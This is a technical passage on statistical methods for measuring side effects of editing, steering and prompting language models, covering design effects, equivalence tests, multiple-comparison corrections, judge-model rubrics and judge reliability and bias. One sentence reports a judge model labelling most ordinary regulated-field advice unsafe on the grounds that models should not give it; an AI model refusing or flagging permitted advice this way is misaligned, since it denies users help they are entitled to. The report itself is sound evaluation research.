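Suppose a researcher collects 10 answers to each of 500 prompts, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 5,000 outputs carry as much information as about 1,350 independent ones. Treating them as 5,000 independent outputs makes confidence intervals too narrow by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.9. Collecting more answers per prompt soon stops helping, since even an unlimited number would carry only as much information as 500/0.3, or about 1,670, independent outputs. Using 5,000 different prompts with one answer each would provide 5,000 independent outputs.

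In a paired comparison, ρ is calculated from the differences between the two models' scores, so it depends on how much the side effect varies from prompt to prompt. Kaplan asked 30 questions, each in six paraphrases. The design effect was 0.9 where the models hardly differed and 3.0 where they differed by 43 points, because the change was much larger on some questions than on others.

The usual remedy is to treat the prompt as the unit, either by averaging the answers to each prompt and analysing the averages, or by using a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts. Kaplan drew 10,000 random samples of 30 questions from the original 30, allowing questions to repeat, and recalculated the difference for each sample. The spread of those differences gives the confidence interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, includes a correction for the same problem.

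TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, and Pope and colleagues needed more answers than that, so they drew 20 to 100 per question. They put all answers to a question in either the discovery set or the test set, so no candidate difference was tested on near-copies of the answers that had suggested it. But their rank test treats every answer as independent, so its p-values on TruthfulQA are probably too small.

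Adding questions also helps more than improving the model that scores the answers. In Kaplan's comparisons, that model contributed 2 to 16 percent of the noise, and the randomness of the tested models contributed most of the rest.

### "No difference found" and "the difference is small"

Suppose a researcher compares warmth on 100 prompts and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error is 0.8/√100 = 0.08. A difference must be at least 2.8 standard errors, or 0.22, for a test at the 5 percent level to detect it 80 percent of the time. The test would miss a real drop of 0.1 about three times in four, so users would learn very little about whether warmth had changed from an accurate report of "no significant difference".

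The problem is worse for rare behaviour. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misbehaviour rate of 0.4 percent from one of 0.9 percent takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model.

To show that a difference is small, the researcher has to start from the assumption that it is at least as large as some margin, and try to reject that assumption. This is called an *equivalence test*. The standard version, TOST (two one-sided tests), tests separately whether the difference is below the upper margin and above the lower one. If each test uses the 5 percent level, this is the same as calculating a 90 percent confidence interval and checking that all of it lies inside the margins.

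For the warmth scores, let the margin be 0.1 and assume that there is no true difference. The number of prompts needed for an 80 percent chance of success is

n = ((1.645 + 1.282) × 0.8 / 0.1)² ≈ 549

The 1.645 comes from the 5 percent significance level. The 1.282 comes from the 80 percent power, with the 20 percent chance of failure split in half because the estimate can stray too far in either direction. Singh's planning formula uses 0.842 instead of 1.282, which would give 396 prompts and only about a 60 percent chance that the test succeeds.

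Halving the margin quadruples the number of prompts needed, to almost 2,200. The comparison also needs more prompts if the true difference is small but not zero. For example, if the true fall in warmth is 0.05, showing that it is less than 0.1 takes about 1,580 prompts.

An experiment can easily fail both kinds of test, neither detecting an effect nor showing that any effect is small. Ong and colleagues tested whether steering directions more similar to the refusal direction have a larger effect on refusal. They found no positive correlation, but with about 50 behaviours per model they also could not show that the correlation was within 0.2 of zero, so the result is inconclusive.

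A difference can also be both distinguishable from zero and small. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared listeners' ratings of two systems on a five-point scale. The 90 percent interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229, which excludes zero but lies within the margin of 0.25.

A finding of equivalence applies only to the conditions tested. With reasoning on, the Qwen model trained on 75 percent harmful advice was within 3 points of the version trained on correct advice, but with reasoning off the two differed by 30 points.

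### Who sets the margin

The result of an equivalence test often depends on the margin. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared ten pairs of models by their average error in predicting text. Five pairs counted as equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten did with a margin of 0.03. A researcher who sets the margin after seeing the data can therefore choose one that gives the result they want.

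Researchers often claim equivalence without naming a margin. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance. In such cases, the researcher can still report the smallest margin that the data would have satisfied. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls this an exclusion bound because it rules out larger effects without showing that smaller ones are negligible. The paper reports a bound of 0.427 standard deviations for one of its own results and treats that result as inconclusive.

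Researchers justify their margins in several ways. Kaplan's earlier paper used a margin of 0.3 rating points because the judge model had not flagged any effect that small as noticeable in pilot runs. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale, about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 percentage points because the gap between its groups of models was 30 to 48 points, and it also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points.

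These choices rest on properties of the scale or the data, not on how much change users say they would accept. That may be enough for translation quality, but a developer who has edited a model benefits from a generous margin. For evaluative drift, the organisation that deploys the model, an outside auditor, or people who rely on its advice should therefore help set the margin. They also need to know how the change is spread across answers, because a mean change of 0.1 could come from every answer becoming very slightly colder or from one answer in 20 moving by two points. If the second would be unacceptable, the plan needs a separate limit on the share of answers that change by a large amount.

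### Testing many traits at once

A study that tests many traits has to correct for false alarms. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 67 traits and an overall level of 5 percent, each trait needs a p-value below 0.00075, which keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5 percent. This stricter threshold requires a larger sample. Pope and colleagues calculated that detecting an AUC of 0.62 with 80 percent power takes 144 scored answers in a single test, but 412 when the 5 percent is divided among 135 tests.

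The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, is far more lenient than the Bonferroni correction when many effects are real. Ong and colleagues tested 3,432 pairs of behaviours in Gemma-3-4B. Bonferroni would have required a p-value below 0.000015, while the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold was about 0.016, and 1,124 pairs passed it. At a false discovery rate of 5 percent, about 56 of those pairs could be false positives. That is acceptable when the aim is to choose what to investigate next, but a developer who would withdraw a model over a single reported harm may prefer Bonferroni.

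Either correction must cover every comparison the researcher made, including unreported ones, and *evalci* applies the correction to all of them by default. Neither adjusts the estimated size of an effect selected because it looked large. After the preliminary run, Kaplan wrote new questions for the trait that had fallen by about 18 points, and on those questions it fell by 12.

Equivalence tests have the opposite problem. A developer who wants to state that none of ten traits changed by more than the margin needs all ten tests to succeed. No correction for multiple comparisons is necessary, because one failure blocks the statement. But if each test has 80 percent power and the traits are independent, all ten succeed only 11 percent of the time, even when nothing has changed. In the warmth example, an 80 percent chance that all ten succeed would take about 990 prompts instead of 549.

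## Scoring named traits with judge models

A researcher who suspects that an edited model has become colder can have a judge model rate the warmth of answers from both the edited model and the base model, then subtract one average from the other. This works for any trait the researcher can describe in words.

### Writing the rubric

A rubric tells the judge model what to rate and what each rating means. Ong and colleagues used one template for 64 of their 67 behaviours. It contains a one-sentence definition of the behaviour, the user's prompt, the model's answer, a description and worked example for each rating from 1 to 4, and finally an instruction to reply with a single number. For the other three behaviours, such as not adding new software libraries in a coding answer, they used a yes-or-no question instead.

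For the tenant's question about the leak, a warmth rubric could give 1 to an answer that only states facts and instructions, and 4 to one that acknowledges that the call may be awkward. A second rubric could rate how firmly the answer recommends telling the landlord. The cooler answer would lose points only on the first rubric, and the answer with the changed verdict only on the second. A single rubric for "good advice" would combine changes in style and values in one score.

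The judge's instructions should not reveal which model wrote the answer or what the intervention was meant to do. The researcher should also settle the wording and the scale before the main experiment. Liu, James and colleagues (2026) found in *JudgeMoE* that the best range of scores differed across combinations of judge model and dataset, so it makes sense to try the scale on a few answers whose ranking is obvious.

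### Scoring answers singly or in pairs

With absolute scoring, the judge model rates one answer at a time. In a pairwise comparison, it reads both models' answers to the same prompt and chooses the one that shows more of the trait. A program shuffles the order of the answers because judge models can favour the first or second position. The result is the edited model's win rate, where 50 percent means no overall preference.

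Absolute scores often miss small differences because both answers get the same number. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) reports identical scores for 67 percent of pairs. It also reports a test in which GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs both by scoring each answer separately and by comparing the two directly. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although a reference measure rated one answer higher. When GPT-5 compared those answers directly, it picked a winner 97.9 percent of the time, and its choices matched the reference 78.5 percent of the time. Accuracy was 66.3 percent for the smallest gaps in quality and 94.1 percent for the largest.

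A forced choice also produces a winner when there is no real difference. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judge models scored two sets of answers on a ten-point scale. The average scores differed by only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other, and neither difference was statistically significant. The same judges still picked winners in pairwise comparisons, and often picked a different one when the comparison was repeated. A single verdict therefore means very little, but if the choices are random, they average out to 50 percent over many prompts, which makes the problem less serious for measuring side effects.

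A win rate measures how consistently a trait changes, but not by how much. Suppose every answer becomes 0.05 points colder and the judge always notices. The edited model's win rate for warmth is zero. If instead one answer in 20 becomes two points colder and the rest stay the same, the average fall is 0.1 points, twice as large, but the win rate is 47.5 percent. Absolute scores measure the size of the change. They also make it easier to compare several intervention strengths, because each answer needs only one rating.

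*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) combines the two formats. For each prompt, the judge model receives five answers from the baseline model and five from a model trained to be more playful or poetic, and rates the trait on a five-point scale from "none" to "dramatic". The five baseline answers show the judge how much answers vary without that training. The comparison is blind only if nothing in the judge's prompt reveals which model produced each group.

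### Using the judge's probabilities

A judge model computes a probability for every possible rating before a program picks one. Instead of recording only the most probable rating, the researcher can take the average weighted by these probabilities, the *expected score*:

s = Σ r · p(r), with p(r) = exp(z(r)) / Σ exp(z(r′))

Here r is a rating, z(r) is the number that the judge model's last layer assigns to that rating's token, and both sums run over the allowed ratings. Suppose the judge gives the ratings 1 to 4 these probabilities:

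| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Most probable | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 2.95 |
| Edited model | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 3 | 2.60 |

The most probable rating is 3 for both answers, but their expected scores differ by 0.35. *TrustJudge* (2025) makes the general point that taking the most probable score discards the shape of the distribution, so two answers that the judge assesses differently can get the same score.

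*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that the mean of the judge's score distribution consistently outperformed the most probable score, whether the judge was rating single answers, pairs or lists. When the judge reasoned in writing first, it often put nearly all the probability on one rating, which removed most of the mean's advantage. Leaving out the reasoning often improved performance. Liu and colleagues also found that scores based on the distribution usually did better.

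The method also takes little compute, because the judge needs only one pass over the text and doesn't have to write anything. But it requires token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide. The alternative is to ask for a rating many times and average the replies.

### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a steering vector built from a plain-language description of a trait, using contrasting answers from a model instructed either to show the trait or to avoid it. According to *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026), the original paper covered only a few traits, including evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers, and Chen and colleagues checked its scores against human ratings.

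Later studies of this kind usually score coherence separately, so that a high trait score for broken text doesn't count as success. *Steering at the Source* (2026) has GPT-4.1-mini rate both the trait and coherence from 0 to 100. The coherence rubric in *ORBIT* (2026) tells the judge to ignore style and factual correctness, and to give 0 to broken text and 100 to a clear, grammatical answer to the question. When a second judge model rescored one model's answers, the two judges' scores correlated at 0.86 for coherence and 0.775 for the steered traits. The judges ranked the steering methods in the same order, except for two methods whose scores were close.

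Zeng and colleagues extended the approach to 53 traits, such as empathy, sarcasm and patience, in two models. They called a trait "natural" if the unsteered model already scored at least 70 out of 100 and steering added no more than 10 points, and "steerable" if it started below 70 and gained at least 10. For Qwen3-8B, 24 traits were natural, 28 were steerable and one was neither. The natural category partly reflects the scale, because a trait that starts above 90 cannot gain more than 10 points. They also steered only towards each trait, so the results don't show how easily a model loses the patience or empathy it has by default, which a developer worried about side effects would want to know.

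They found that adding a second vector can undo the first. They steered Qwen3-8B towards two traits at once, testing all 171 pairs of 19 general traits. A combination counted as destructive if both traits scored more than 20 points lower than when each was steered alone. This happened only in pairs of steerable traits, never when one was natural.

### How 67 behaviours affect one another

Ong and colleagues looked for side effects much more broadly. They steered one behaviour at a time and had the judge model Gemma-4-31B score every answer on all 67 behaviours, using the expected score. For each prompt p, the slope of the scores for behaviour j against the steering strength α is

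β(p) = Σ (α − ᾱ) s / Σ (α − ᾱ)²

where s is a score, ᾱ is the average strength and the sums run over the 20 answers to that prompt. The average slope over the 96 prompts, M(i,j), is the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j. Arranged with one row per steered behaviour and one column per scored behaviour, these numbers form the *cross-effect matrix*. The diagonal holds each behaviour's effect on itself, and everything else is a side effect.

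To make rows comparable, Ong and colleagues multiplied each slope by the width of the range of steering strengths used. Suppose the average warmth scores at strengths −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 are 3.0, 2.9, 2.8, 2.7 and 2.6. The slope is −0.1 and the width is 4, so the reported effect is −0.4. The range covers steering in both directions, so a developer who steers the base model in only one direction would see about half that effect, in this case a fall from 2.8 to 2.6.

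After correction for multiple testing, 33 percent of the tested pairs showed a side effect in Gemma-3-4B, 49 percent in Gemma-3-12B and 50 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative affected 36 behaviours, while steering towards the detection of harmful intent affected only 9. The largest side effect in that model came from steering towards clear explanations of policy, which raised the initiative shown in the answers by 1.09 points on the four-point scale.

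Most effects were much smaller. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, depending on the model, and the design could typically detect effects no smaller than 0.10 to 0.12 points. The median would be lower if it included the effects too small to detect. In the researchers' small check, random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The detection limit is still too high for some purposes. Even with about 128,000 generated answers per model, the study could only just detect a 0.1-point change in warmth, which might matter to a developer.

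A second judge model from another family ranked a subset of the answers in almost the same order as the first (a rank correlation of 0.93). The judge agreed less well with a person. One of the researchers rated 20 answers for each of 15 important behaviours by correcting ratings that a language model had drafted, without seeing the judge's scores. The rank correlation with the judge reached the preset threshold of 0.70 for only four behaviours, including empathy and the detection of harmful intent. The evidence that steering has widespread side effects is strong, but a single entry in the matrix may not measure exactly the behaviour it is labelled with.

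### From terse to elaborate

One pattern accounts for about 64 percent of the variance in the matrix in all three models. Steering tends to make answers either more elaborate or more terse. More elaborate answers score higher for initiative, examples and step-by-step teaching, and lower for punchiness and for keeping to the question. Mathematically, the pattern gives each steered behaviour i a number a(i) and each scored behaviour j a number b(j), and approximates the side effect as

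effect of i on j ≈ a(i) · b(j)

Here a(i) is how much steering behaviour i makes the answers more elaborate, and b(j) is how strongly that added elaboration affects the score for behaviour j.

Overlapping rubrics could have produced the pattern, since a judge might give every long answer high marks for both examples and initiative. Ong and colleagues tested this by scoring unsteered answers on the same 67 behaviours. The strongest pattern in those scores explained only 8.6 to 10 percent of the variance, so the rubrics alone don't produce the pattern seen with steering. Length also explained only part of it. A model based only on how steering changes length and how each score depends on length explained 11 to 19 percent of the variation in the effects.

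This suggests scoring elaboration first when checking an edited model, because many other changes may follow from it. Scoring elaboration alone isn't enough, because the pattern accounts for less than half of the effect in 43 to 50 percent of the significant side effects. In the two Gemma models, it also explains relatively little of the change in safety behaviours, which developers often most want to check.

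### Pairs with opposite signs

In some pairs of behaviours, such as thoroughness and the disclosure of uncertainty, steering towards A increases B, but steering towards B reduces A. Among the pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26 percent had effects with opposite signs. Most of these reversals are probably real, since a stricter test, which required both effects in a pair to be significant in their observed directions, confirmed all 39 in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 that could be tested in Gemma-3-12B and 46 of 53 in Qwen2.5-7B.

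Developers often check for side effects by calculating the cosine similarity of two steering directions, which is their dot product after scaling both to length 1. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it predicts the same sign for the first direction's effect on the second trait and the second direction's effect on the first trait. When those effects have opposite signs, one of the predictions must be wrong.

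Differences in how elaborate answers are can produce such reversals. Suppose that more elaborate answers score higher for both behaviours, and that steering towards A makes answers more elaborate. This steering then also raises the score for B. Steering towards B could still lower the score for A if it makes answers shorter, perhaps because a quick "I'm not sure" replaces a long explanation. It would take a separate test to establish whether this explains the reversals that Ong and colleagues found.

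### Forecasting side effects before steering

Building the matrix is expensive, so Ong and colleagues tried to predict it from ordinary, unsteered answers. For each behaviour j they trained a probe, a vector r(j) whose dot product with the activations at a later layer predicts the judge's score. They also fitted a matrix W that predicts the activations at that layer from those at the steering layer, four or five layers earlier. The forecast for steering along v(i) is

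predicted effect of i on j = (W v(i)) · r(j)

This formula can give different signs for A's effect on B and B's effect on A because it uses one vector to steer a behaviour and another to detect it. For example, let W leave vectors unchanged, and let v(A) = (1, 0), v(B) = (0, 1), r(A) = (1, −1) and r(B) = (1, 1). Steering towards A changes B by v(A) · r(B) = 1, while steering towards B changes A by v(B) · r(A) = −1. Each steering vector still increases its own behaviour by 1.

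The forecast needed 1,288 to 2,039 answers per model, compared with about 128,000 for the full matrix. For a steered behaviour whose effects were not used to build it, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.35 to 0.39. Cosine similarity gave 0.14 to 0.28, and measurement noise would have limited a perfect forecast to 0.83 to 0.91. These results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours per model that the probes could recognise reliably. Across all 67 behaviours, the correlation fell to 0.22 to 0.30.

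The forecast got the direction right for 68 to 78 percent of the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common direction. Cosine similarity was right for 66 to 75 percent of its own top tenth, and a direct comparison on matched cases showed no clear difference between the two methods. The forecast's clearer advantage is that it also covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

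A developer could use the forecast to choose additional traits to score, but not to decide which ones to skip. The top tenth of its predicted effects included only 18 to 23 percent of the largest measured ones. A list of the behaviours that react most to steering in general identified large effects better, but making that list requires the measured matrix.

### Thirteen style words

In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used pairwise comparisons to study the effects of prompting a model for a style. They collected style words from the prompts in 125 papers on conversational agents and kept 13 common ones, including "friendly", "professional", "expert" and "curious". Eight models answered 100 opening messages from everyday conversations and 100 from task-oriented chats. The neutral prompt named only the topic, and the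 styled prompt added an instruction such as "Please be friendly in your response."

These effects come from prompts rather than direct changes to the models' activations or weights, so the results don't show how often steering or unlearning causes the same shifts. But they show that styles are hard to change separately, even when the instruction is in plain words.

Because longer answers can seem more helpful or more expert, Cho and colleagues controlled for length. For each message, a model first wrote five neutral answers with no length limit. The researchers then told it to use about the average word count of those five in every later answer, neutral or styled. They also dropped "concise", "detailed" and "short" from their list of styles. These controls keep length from skewing the comparison, but they also hide any side effect on length, which users would notice if the model's answers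 weren't restricted.

The judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, compared a styled answer with a neutral one, in random order, and picked the more friendly, more professional and so on, with no ties allowed. The win rates form a 13-by-13 matrix of requested styles against scored styles, like the one from the steering study.

When Llama 3.1 8B had to be friendly in everyday conversation, its answers were judged more professional than neutral answers in 188 of 500 comparisons (37.6 percent), 12.4 points below an even split. If the comparisons were independent, the standard error would be √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points, and the gap would be about 5.5 standard errors. But the comparisons come from only 100 messages, each with five friendly answers compared with the same neutral answer. In the worst case, the five verdicts for a message always agree and count as one. The standard error is then 5 points and the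 gap is about 2.5 standard errors, which would still be unusual by chance.

Cho and colleagues use "side effect" more narrowly than usual, for a significant shift that goes against what the meanings of the two words suggest. They measured the similarity of the words with an embedding model, which turns text into vectors, and ranked the shifts by

score = |N − Z| × min(|N|, |Z|)

N is how far the win rate is above or below 50 percent, and Z is how similar the two words are compared with the average pair. Both are in standardised units. The score counts only if N and Z have opposite signs. "Friendly" and "professional" are more similar than average (Z = 1.467), but asking for one reduced the other (N = −0.789). The score is the difference between Z and N multiplied by the size of N, which is 2.256 × 0.789, or 1.78. In everyday conversation, this pair ranked first for six of the eight models.

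The broader results don't depend on this definition. Averaged over the models and both types of conversation, a request for one style moved the win rate for another 16.6 points away from 50 percent. In 55.8 percent of the pairs, the shift was at least 10 points and significant after correction for multiple tests. Similarity between the style words explained only 12.9 percent of the variation. As with steering, some effects changed direction when the requested and measured styles were swapped. In everyday conversation, asking for "helpful" made answers more outgoing, but asking for "outgoing" made them less helpful.

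To see what might cause the loss of professionalism, Cho and colleagues compared the wording of friendly and neutral answers from Gemma-4-E4B. The friendly answers used more words like "wonderful" and "lovely", and more exclamation marks. Of the pairs where the judge found the friendly answer less professional, 66.9 percent had an exclamation mark only in the friendly answer, compared with 29.2 percent of the other pairs. The features that make an answer friendly may therefore also make it seem less professional, although this correlation doesn't prove it.

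### Trying to undo a side effect

Cho and colleagues then tried four ways to correct the top-ranked shift for each model and type of conversation. The simplest was a longer prompt, such as "Please be friendly but professional." The second kept the original prompt and added a steering vector for the affected style. The other two fine-tuned the model on answers to the longer prompt. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate those answers, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it to favour them over answers to the original prompt.

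The table shows the average change in each style's win rate, in percentage points. For the affected style, a positive number means a successful correction. The table also shows how often the requested style's win rate against the neutral answers fell below 50% ("lost"), and how often the affected style's win rate ended on the desired side of 50% ("corrected").

| Remedy | Requested style: change | Requested style: lost | Affected style: change | Affected style: corrected |
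|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer prompt | −13.5 | 12.5% | +28.5 | 87.5% |
| Steering | −21.9 | 41.7% | +19.2 | 50.0% |
| SFT | −22.1 | 16.7% | +26.6 | 83.3% |
| DPO | −26.9 | 58.3% | +29.8 | 50.0% |

All four remedies weakened the requested style, and the longer prompt weakened it least. The comparison is slightly uneven because the prompt's results also include two commercial models that the researchers couldn't steer or fine-tune.

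The averages combine very different results. With DPO, Qwen3.5-9B's win rate for "professional" in everyday conversation rose from 15 to 89 percent, but its win rate for "friendly" fell from 94 to 43 percent. Gemma-4-31B's win rate for "professional" rose only from 16 to 17 percent with DPO. Cho and colleagues scored only the requested and affected styles after each remedy. The original prompts had shifted many other styles, so the remedies may have done so too. A developer who corrects one side effect would need to score the full list of traits again to check for others.

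### Steered summaries

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, found far fewer side effects when they steered 13 models summarising conversations, news and scientific papers. They steered sentiment, toxicity, readability and topic, and scored the summaries mostly with word lists or small single-trait classifiers, which take less compute than a judge model. Steering towards toxicity made the sentiment more negative, but steering sentiment did not noticeably change toxicity. The other traits hardly affected one another until the text itself broke down.

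This is compatible with the results for 67 behaviours. Braun and colleagues measured only a few traits, and writing a short summary of a given article gives a model little opportunity to take extra initiative or add advice. The toxicity they measured was also close to zero before steering, so they could not have detected a decrease.

To check the classifiers, GPT-5-mini rated 250 summaries from 0 to 1 at each of several strengths of readability steering. At a strength of −1, towards more complex language, the simplicity score fell from 0.80 to 0.17, while faithfulness to the article fell only from 0.93 to 0.89 and fluency from 0.98 to 0.94. At −2, fluency was down to 0.38. Between −2 and −5, the classifier's readability score moved towards simpler text, while GPT-5-mini's moved towards more complex text. A trait score is hard to interpret once the writing breaks down.

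Steering can also make a summary inaccurate while the text is still readable. In one example, the unsteered Llama-3.2-1B wrote in its summary of an article that the airline Finnair had been criticised on social media for its handling of an air disaster. With positive sentiment steering at a strength of 1.5, the model began its summary of the same article by writing that Finnair had been praised for its efforts to reassure passengers. A researcher who scored only sentiment would count this as a successful change of tone, so the researcher also needs a rubric for checking the summary against the article.

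## When a judge model's scores can be trusted

A judge model is *reliable* if it gives the same score again, or if other judges give that score too. It is *valid* if its scores measure the trait named in the rubric. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from the social sciences, where random errors make a measurement unreliable and systematic errors make it invalid. Suppose two judges of warmth mostly react to exclamation marks. Each will rate an answer the same way every time, and they will agree with each other, but neither measures warmth. The rank correlation of 0.93 between the two judges in Ong and colleagues' study is therefore evidence of reliability only.

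### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges can agree most of the time without measuring anything. If each labels a random 5 percent of answers as cold, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5 percent of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for these two judges and 1 for perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha (α) does the same job for more than two judges.

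In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judge models answer six yes-or-no questions about each response from GPT-4o-mini. It responded to 300 English prompts asking for decisions or for advice in regulated fields such as finance, and to 56 about violence, crime and similar subjects. The table shows how much the judges agreed.

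| Question about the response | Advice: agreement | Advice: α | Violence and crime: agreement | Violence and crime: α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Is it helpful? | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Is it safe? | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
| Does it explain itself? | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
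| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

The judges agreed on whether advice was safe 74 percent of the time, which is no better than chance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice, while the other judges accepted most of it.

A low α can also mean that the sample contains too few examples of a trait. Suppose two judges each flag one answer in 100 as cold, but not the same one. They agree on 98 answers, yet κ is about −0.01. For this reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits κ and reports measures that are less sensitive to rare labels. Another remedy is to add answers that clearly show the trait to the sample.

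*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest of these audits, covering 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, every judge's raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 points higher than its kappa. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had 84.9 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.51. Chance explains only part of this gap, since 84.9 percent agreement on two equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.70. The agreement figure also leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, while kappa probably includes them. Ties matter when measuring side effects because a base model and its edited version often give nearly equivalent answers.

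A judge's performance on one benchmark is also a poor predictor of its performance on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can pick the objectively correct answer.

### Why judges share errors

Judge models learn from similar text, and researchers usually give them the same rubric. If several judges react to the same misleading cue, their agreement adds little evidence. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on pairs of answers with a known better answer. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. The errors of two judges had an average correlation of 0.21. The formula for the design effect applies here too, with judges in place of repeated answers:

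effective number of judges = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Stronger judges made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose correctly 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Some of these shared errors may come from incorrect reference labels, which would make every accurate judge appear wrong on the same pair.

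*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine judges provided the equivalent of 2.0 to 2.4 independent votes, and that the best single judge did better than the panel. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a cheaper kind of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

Counting every vote as separate evidence can change a conclusion. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 pairs, with ten votes per pair. In up to 28 percent of the samples, the difference was significant when the test treated all 1,000 votes as independent, but not when it treated each pair as one observation. A mixed panel helps somewhat. Adding five weaker open-weight judges to six strong ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8, but the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok still had the most accurate majority vote.

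### The order of the answers

In pairwise comparisons, a judge may choose an answer because of its position. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of answers in both orders to judges from four open-weight model families. Reversing the order changed the winner in 55.4 percent of pairs. Independent random choices would change it in only half, so position must have influenced the judges.

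Shuffling the order keeps this habit from favouring either model, but it doesn't restore the lost information. Suppose the judge follows position in a share f of the pairs, and the edited model wins a share w of the rest. With shuffling,

expected win rate = 0.5f + (1 − f)w

If f is 0.5 and w is 0.6, the win rate is 55 percent, and half of the effect has disappeared.

Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't reveal position bias. In Norman and colleagues' audit, Qwen 3 8B picked its favoured position 69 percent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 62.5 percent, yet each model's repeated verdicts agreed almost perfectly (above 0.95), which is unsurprising at temperature zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no position bias, so a result for one model doesn't carry over to others in its family.

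A judge's position bias on one task doesn't carry over to other tasks. On MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 was 4 points away from an even split between the first and second positions. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) had it compare news summaries, its verdict depended on their order in 908 pairs, and in 794 of those it chose whichever summary came second.

Scoring one answer at a time avoids bias from the order of the answers, but the order of items within the rubric can still matter. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared a fixed rubric order with a balanced set of orders. The top-ranked answer differed between the two for 21 to 38 percent of prompts, even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge.

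### Length and presentation

Steering often makes answers more elaborate or terser, so a judge that rewards length could report changes in many traits at once. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer of two summaries won about 74 percent of decided comparisons, though it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The longer summaries may also have been better.

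*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality by adding filler to answers. A positive score means the judge tended to prefer the padded version. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. When the shorter version lacked real content, all five judges in the study usually preferred the complete one. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of these four judges, but they used existing pairs of answers, which differ in much more than length. The filler test is therefore better evidence about length itself. A researcher can repeat the test by padding some of the base model's answers and checking whether their warmth scores change.

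Presentation can also distort a judge's scores. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) told Qwen3.5-27B to write as if it knew the user well, but gave it no information about the user. The judge's score for personalisation rose from 1.90 to 8.89 out of 10. Chehbouni and colleagues describe a related fault, in which judges mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance, so an intervention that makes the text less polished may appear to change its substance.

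Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested whether rewording a piece of advice changes a judge's verdict on it. They reworded each piece in ten ways, such as making it more formal or putting the verdict at the end. The facts and the overall assessment were supposed to stay the same, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching verdicts on safety only 78 percent of the time (α = 0.34). Some rewordings made the endorsement stronger or weaker, which could justify a different verdict, but the result shows how a judge can score a change in style as a change in values.

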